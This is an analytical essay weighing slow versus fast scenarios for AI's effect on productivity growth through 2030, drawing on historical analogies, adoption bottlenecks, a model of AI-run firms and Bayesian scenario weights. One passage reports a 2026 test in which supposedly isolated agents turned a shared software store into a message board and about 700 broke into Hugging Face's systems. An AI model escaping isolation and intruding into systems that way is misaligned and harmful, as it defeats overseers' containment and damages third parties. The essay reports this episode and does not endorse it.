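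Growth has accelerated sharply only twice, with the spread of farming and with the Industrial Revolution. World output took centuries to double in the farming era and now doubles in roughly 25 years. Another jump of that size would make it double every year or two. But two accelerations in about 10,000 years imply odds of one in a thousand that another begins in any given five-year period. The odds must be higher when machines are doing original mathematics, though two cases are too few to show how much higher. The Industrial Revolution was also slow compared with the timescale of a forecast for 2030, since steam added less than 0.02 percentage points to annual growth before 1830.

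People often compare AI with a particular set of earlier technologies without defending the choice. *Closing the AI Hype Gap* (2026) notes that job losses from technology have fallen as a share of employment over 30 years of automation, and sees no particular reason to expect AI to break the pattern soon. It also cites a Goldman Sachs projection that AI will raise unemployment by half a percentage point for about two years, as earlier technologies did. This record is a sensible starting point, but the machines and software of those 30 years mostly did routine work, and the dispute is over whether AI belongs in the same class.

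### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Baily and colleagues ask which kind of invention generative AI most resembles, and use three older inventions to show how different kinds affect growth.

The light bulb raised productivity growth only while workplaces were installing it. The dynamo, which generates electricity, kept improving and led to further inventions, such as new factory layouts. The microscope made research more productive.

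The dynamo's effect lasts longer because it led to further inventions. Suppose an invention raises productivity by 5 percent over ten years and leads to nothing else. Annual growth is then about half a percentage point higher for that decade. If the invention instead leads to another of the same size every five years, two are spreading at once after the first five years, and annual growth is about one point higher for as long as new inventions keep coming.

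Baily and colleagues expect a technology that improves research, as the microscope did, to raise growth for a sustained period. In Korinek and colleagues' model, however, the boost eventually fades as ideas become harder to find.

In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), Baily, Byrne and colleagues find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and a tool that makes research more productive, like the microscope. Their strongest evidence is that the technology keeps improving. A graphics chip that cost $349 in 2007 could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second, while one that cost $299 in 2024 could do 15.1 trillion, so the price of a calculation fell by about 98%. The cost of training a model of a given size also halved about every eight months through 2024.

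Their evidence of further inventions is weaker. They list ChatGPT, which let people use a language model without programming, along with coding assistants, agents and tools for connecting AI to robots. Most of these are products of the AI industry, more like better electric motors than the rearranged factories that produced electricity's largest gains.

The case for comparing AI to the microscope also has gaps. Patents related to AI rose by about 50 percent, but they reached that level in 2019, before ChatGPT existed, and they measure research on AI rather than research done with it. Since 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter have mentioned AI in connection with research, which shows interest but not results. In spring 2026, Baily and colleagues considered it unsettled whether language models could discover fundamental laws or only apply rules of thumb. AI has since produced proofs showing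 that it can make major discoveries, at least in mathematics.

Even if generative AI proves as important as the electric dynamo, it might not raise productivity growth above its usual rate. Baily and colleagues note that the gains from earlier information technology, including older forms of AI, may be fading. Past productivity growth already includes the gains from a long series of such technologies, so generative AI may have to contribute a lot just to keep growth where it is. Forecasts that add AI's whole effect to the historical trend assume that other sources of growth are not slowing.

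### The case for a slow path

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known argument for gradual change in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They present this as the median outcome and don't give probabilities.

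*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes four stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of products, the decision to adopt them and their spread through the economy. It argues that each stage has its own speed limit, so faster progress in the laboratory doesn't speed up the other stages by the same amount. Narayanan, in slides with the same title, uses programming as an example. The language model is the invention, the AI code editor is the product, and people making simple apps for themselves are early adopters. Testing the model doesn't show whether the product is useful.

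Safety is one limit on how quickly AI can be adopted. Prospect magazine reports that Narayanan and Kapoor point to AI tools for predicting conditions such as sepsis, which often failed when hospitals tried them in real use, and to self-driving cars, which took far longer than expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. Legal liability also slows adoption. A hospital that is responsible for a wrong diagnosis has good reason to keep a doctor checking the AI's work, which uses up some of the time saved.

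Cost can also limit which firms adopt AI. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* examines the expense of adapting an AI system to each firm's needs, and MIT Sloan's *Scale makes firms' automation efforts worth the investment* argues that automation pays only if a firm does a task often enough to spread the fixed cost. Suppose a small firm spends $50,000 a year on processing invoices and AI could halve that. If adapting the AI costs $200,000 and the system lasts five years, the firm pays $40,000 a year to save $25,000. A firm with ten times as many invoices would pay the same $40,000 a year to save $250,000.

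Reorganisation may take longest. Baily and colleagues note that earlier forms of AI spread mainly among firms that had been digital from the start and had little to reorganise. In studies of healthcare, finance and electricity, they also found that regulation, skill shortages and high costs often held back generative AI.

Recent data from software firms support this argument. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, tracked 300 million work events, such as code changes and meetings, at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both assistants and agents made coding more productive, but firms' software output rose by less. When firms used agents, reviews of new code took longer, drew more comments and led to more requests for changes.

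### The case for a faster path

Much of the historical delay came from obstacles that AI users don't face. A mill had to buy a steam engine, and a factory needed wiring, motors and a supply of cheap power. Firms already have computers and internet connections, and an improved model reaches all its users as soon as the developer releases it. Suppliers still have to build data centres, but customers don't have to wait for their own.

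AI is also improving faster than specialists expect. Mollick (2026), in *The Organizational AI Gap*, reports that traders on betting markets expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2035. A mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved it within weeks, in November 2026. A forecast that assumes AI will improve at the rate steam engines did will greatly underestimate what AI can do, however quickly people adopt it.

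Firms may also need to reorganise less to use AI agents than they did to use electric motors. An agent can read the same files, use the same software and answer the same emails as an employee, so a firm can give it work much as it would a new hire. Agents can even do some of the reorganising, for example by writing the software that connects two old databases. This would lower the cost of adapting AI to a small firm.

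The gains could grow abruptly as agents become more reliable. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a series of steps, several of which AI can do in a row without a person in between. In the model, better AI raises productivity non-linearly. Suppose a job has ten steps and one mistake spoils the result. An agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes only 35 percent of jobs correctly (0.9^10), so someone has to check every step. At 99 percent per step, it finishes 90 percent of jobs correctly, and a single check at the end may be enough. A small improvement in reliability could turn a tool that barely saves time into one that does most of the job.

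Research is the other possible source of rapid growth. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), Ben Jones and co-authors estimate that if AI did everything that doesn't require physical work, research output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, and could triple or quadruple in chemistry and biology, where laboratory work limits the gain. Wide use of current AI alone could double output in some fields. These estimates are for research output, so any effect on the wider economy would come later.

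### How each side answers the other

People who expect slow change accept that AI is easy to deliver, but argue that firms still need time to reorganise around it. Easy delivery has produced many users, but AI assisted only 6.3 percent of American work hours in spring 2026. Each improvement may also be getting more expensive. According to EconoTimes, a chart by Seb Krier shows that an index of AI capability tracked by METR rose by 6.58 points per billion dollars of AI spending in 2024, but by only 0.76 points per billion in the third quarter of 2026. A point on the index may not be worth the same at every level, so the fall in value for money could be smaller than it looks.

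They can also point to the limits of agents in practice. Executives tell Mollick that teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive. These are anecdotes, but the accounts are similar across manufacturers, banks and consultancies. He finds no similar gains across whole companies, because the teams cause conflict with other departments and current AI suits one person working alone better than a large organisation.

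Those who expect faster change can draw a different lesson from the same teams. If three people can do the work of a department, they can leave and start a competitor that has nothing to reorganise. Customers would move to the new firm even if the old one never adapted. New firms need time to win customers, hire and raise money, but this could still be faster than persuading a bank to redesign itself. Safety rules and liability also slow AI much less in marketing or bookkeeping than in medicine. The review bottleneck that Chen and Stratton found may ease once AI can do more of the reviewing.

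Critics of *AI as Normal Technology* often accept much of its account of adoption. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that benchmarks can mislead and that AI spreads slowly where safety matters. It mainly objects that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. That could be true even if growth stayed ordinary until 2030.

The strongest challenge to relying on the historical record is that AI might begin to improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, maintains that AI's effects depend on deployment even if AI can improve itself. More cautiously, Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, considers the normal-technology framework correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through self-improvement, though he doubts that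 any single laboratory breakthrough would suddenly put everyone out of work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expect human and organisational change to set the pace.

For established firms, forecasts of slow change through 2030 have better evidence than forecasts of fast change, because studies of those firms keep finding the same bottlenecks. History is a much weaker guide to what AI will be able to do and to firms built around AI from the start, which had no close equivalent in the age of steam.

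### When AI agents can run a firm

*Organizing Intelligence*, a paper by three Google DeepMind researchers (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), uses a model to show how history could be a good guide for years and then suddenly stop being one. It distinguishes competence, which is skill at tasks such as coding or writing, from coordination, which is how well workers, whether people or copies of an AI model, build on one another's efforts.

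Competence in the model depends heavily on a worker's or a team's weakest skill. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8, and so does a writer with the reverse scores. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5. Human teams can therefore outperform an AI that beats the average person working alone. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, applies similar reasoning to the tasks within one job, where a single badly done task can ruin the result.

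Coordination determines how large a firm should be. In the model's main example, output per worker in a firm of *m* workers with average coordination *c* is

competence × e^(1.75*m*/(1+*m*)) × (1+*m*)^(*c*−1).

The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the cost of keeping everyone working together, which rises with size as long as *c* is below 1. Output per worker is highest when the firm has

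1.75/(1 − *c*) − 1 workers.

| Coordination | Best number of workers |
|---|---|
| 0.75 (human specialists) | 6 |
| 0.78 (human specialists with a good coordinator) | 7 |
| 0.90 | 16–17 |
| 0.96 | 43 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Better task skills make a firm more productive but don't change its best size, because competence isn't in the formula for that size. Once the value for coordination exceeds 1, a bigger firm is always more productive, and one giant AI firm can take over any market large enough to buy its output. Smaller markets can still support human firms.

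Employment can fall gradually or all at once. In one example, people and AI work in the same firm, and its employment of human specialists falls smoothly from 4.58 to zero as the AI's task skills rise from 3 to about 3.3. In another, people and AI work in separate firms, and all twelve human specialists have jobs until AI coordination reaches about 0.85, well short of 1. AI-only firms then become cheaper than human ones, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs. Employment data from just before that point would have shown no sign of the coming job losses.

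Imas and colleagues use the model to explain why AI has changed the economy so little. AI now matches people at many tasks, but AI agents work together badly. They cite studies in which groups of agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, and in which adding agents cut performance on step-by-step planning by 39 to 70 percent. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents.

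Agents may be closer to coordinating than those figures suggest. In a cybersecurity test in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a shared store of software and turned it into a message board. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues count this as a failure because the agents abandoned their assigned work, but it was also a large joint effort that nobody had organised for them.

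The model has no dates, and Imas and colleagues stress that its results are scenarios rather than forecasts. They call the formula for output per worker a little "ad hoc". The model also leaves out regulators and lets firms rent as many copies of the AI as they want at a fixed price, so it can't show how fast an all-AI firm would grow in practice.

Imas expects AI to affect wages before employment. That prediction already looks doubtful, because in American payroll records the hiring of young workers fell while pay hardly changed. Either AI did not cause much of that fall, or employers adjust wages more slowly than in Imas's model.

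### Weighing the three paths

A forecaster who finds both sides partly convincing can give each scenario a weight. The MIT Stone Center converts Korinek and colleagues' modest, substantial and extreme scenarios into average additions to TFP growth of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points a year. In the illustrative weights below, the 60 percent on the modest scenario reflects the historical record, and the 10 percent on the extreme scenario reflects the chance that AI breaks with it.

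| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra TFP growth, points a year | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 | |
| Starting weight | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Weight × extra growth | 0.072 | 0.153 | 0.210 | 0.435 |
| Assumed probability of today's small effects | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | |
| Starting weight × that probability | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Updated weight | 64% | 29% | 7% | 100% |
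| Updated weight × extra growth | 0.077 | 0.146 | 0.150 | 0.373 |

The average is about 0.44 points a year, more than three times the figure for the most likely path. Nearly half of that average comes from the least likely path. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about the median outcome even if the average is much higher. The average also depends heavily on the probability of the extreme path, which nobody can estimate well. Moving ten percentage points of probability from the modest path to the extreme one raises the average to 0.63 points.

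The lower rows use Bayes' rule to account for AI's small effect on the economy so far. Each new weight is the starting weight times the probability of seeing such small effects on that path, divided by the sum of these products, 0.84, so that the new weights add up to 100 percent. The average falls only to about 0.37 points, because small effects were fairly likely on all three paths. The extreme path's weight would fall to 1 percent only if today's data had a probability of about 0.08 on that path.

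The assumed probabilities may even be too far apart. Korinek and colleagues note that the muted effects so far are consistent both with AI's impact staying small and with a much larger change only beginning. Under their formula and published inputs, the paths differ little at first. The table gives the resulting gain in TFP over an economy without AI, using their full model's results for 2030.

| Date | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
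|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Start of 2027 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Start of 2028 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Start of 2030 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |

The mid-2026 gap is far too small to detect in national statistics. Most of the growth on the two larger paths is still to come, so their six-year averages understate how fast productivity would grow in the late 2020s if either path came true.

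Data for 2027 will be much more informative about the extreme path, which adds 1.9 points to TFP growth that year. Yearly growth in US labour productivity has stayed between 1.9 and 3.3 percent since the start of 2024, so an addition of that size would probably stand out. If the probability of an ordinary 2027 is 0.9 on the modest path, 0.7 on the substantial one and 0.05 on the extreme one, then an ordinary year would cut the extreme path's weight from 7 percent to under half a percent, and the average from 0.37 to 0.23 points. The modest and substantial paths would still be hard to tell apart, and an acceleration could still begin later.
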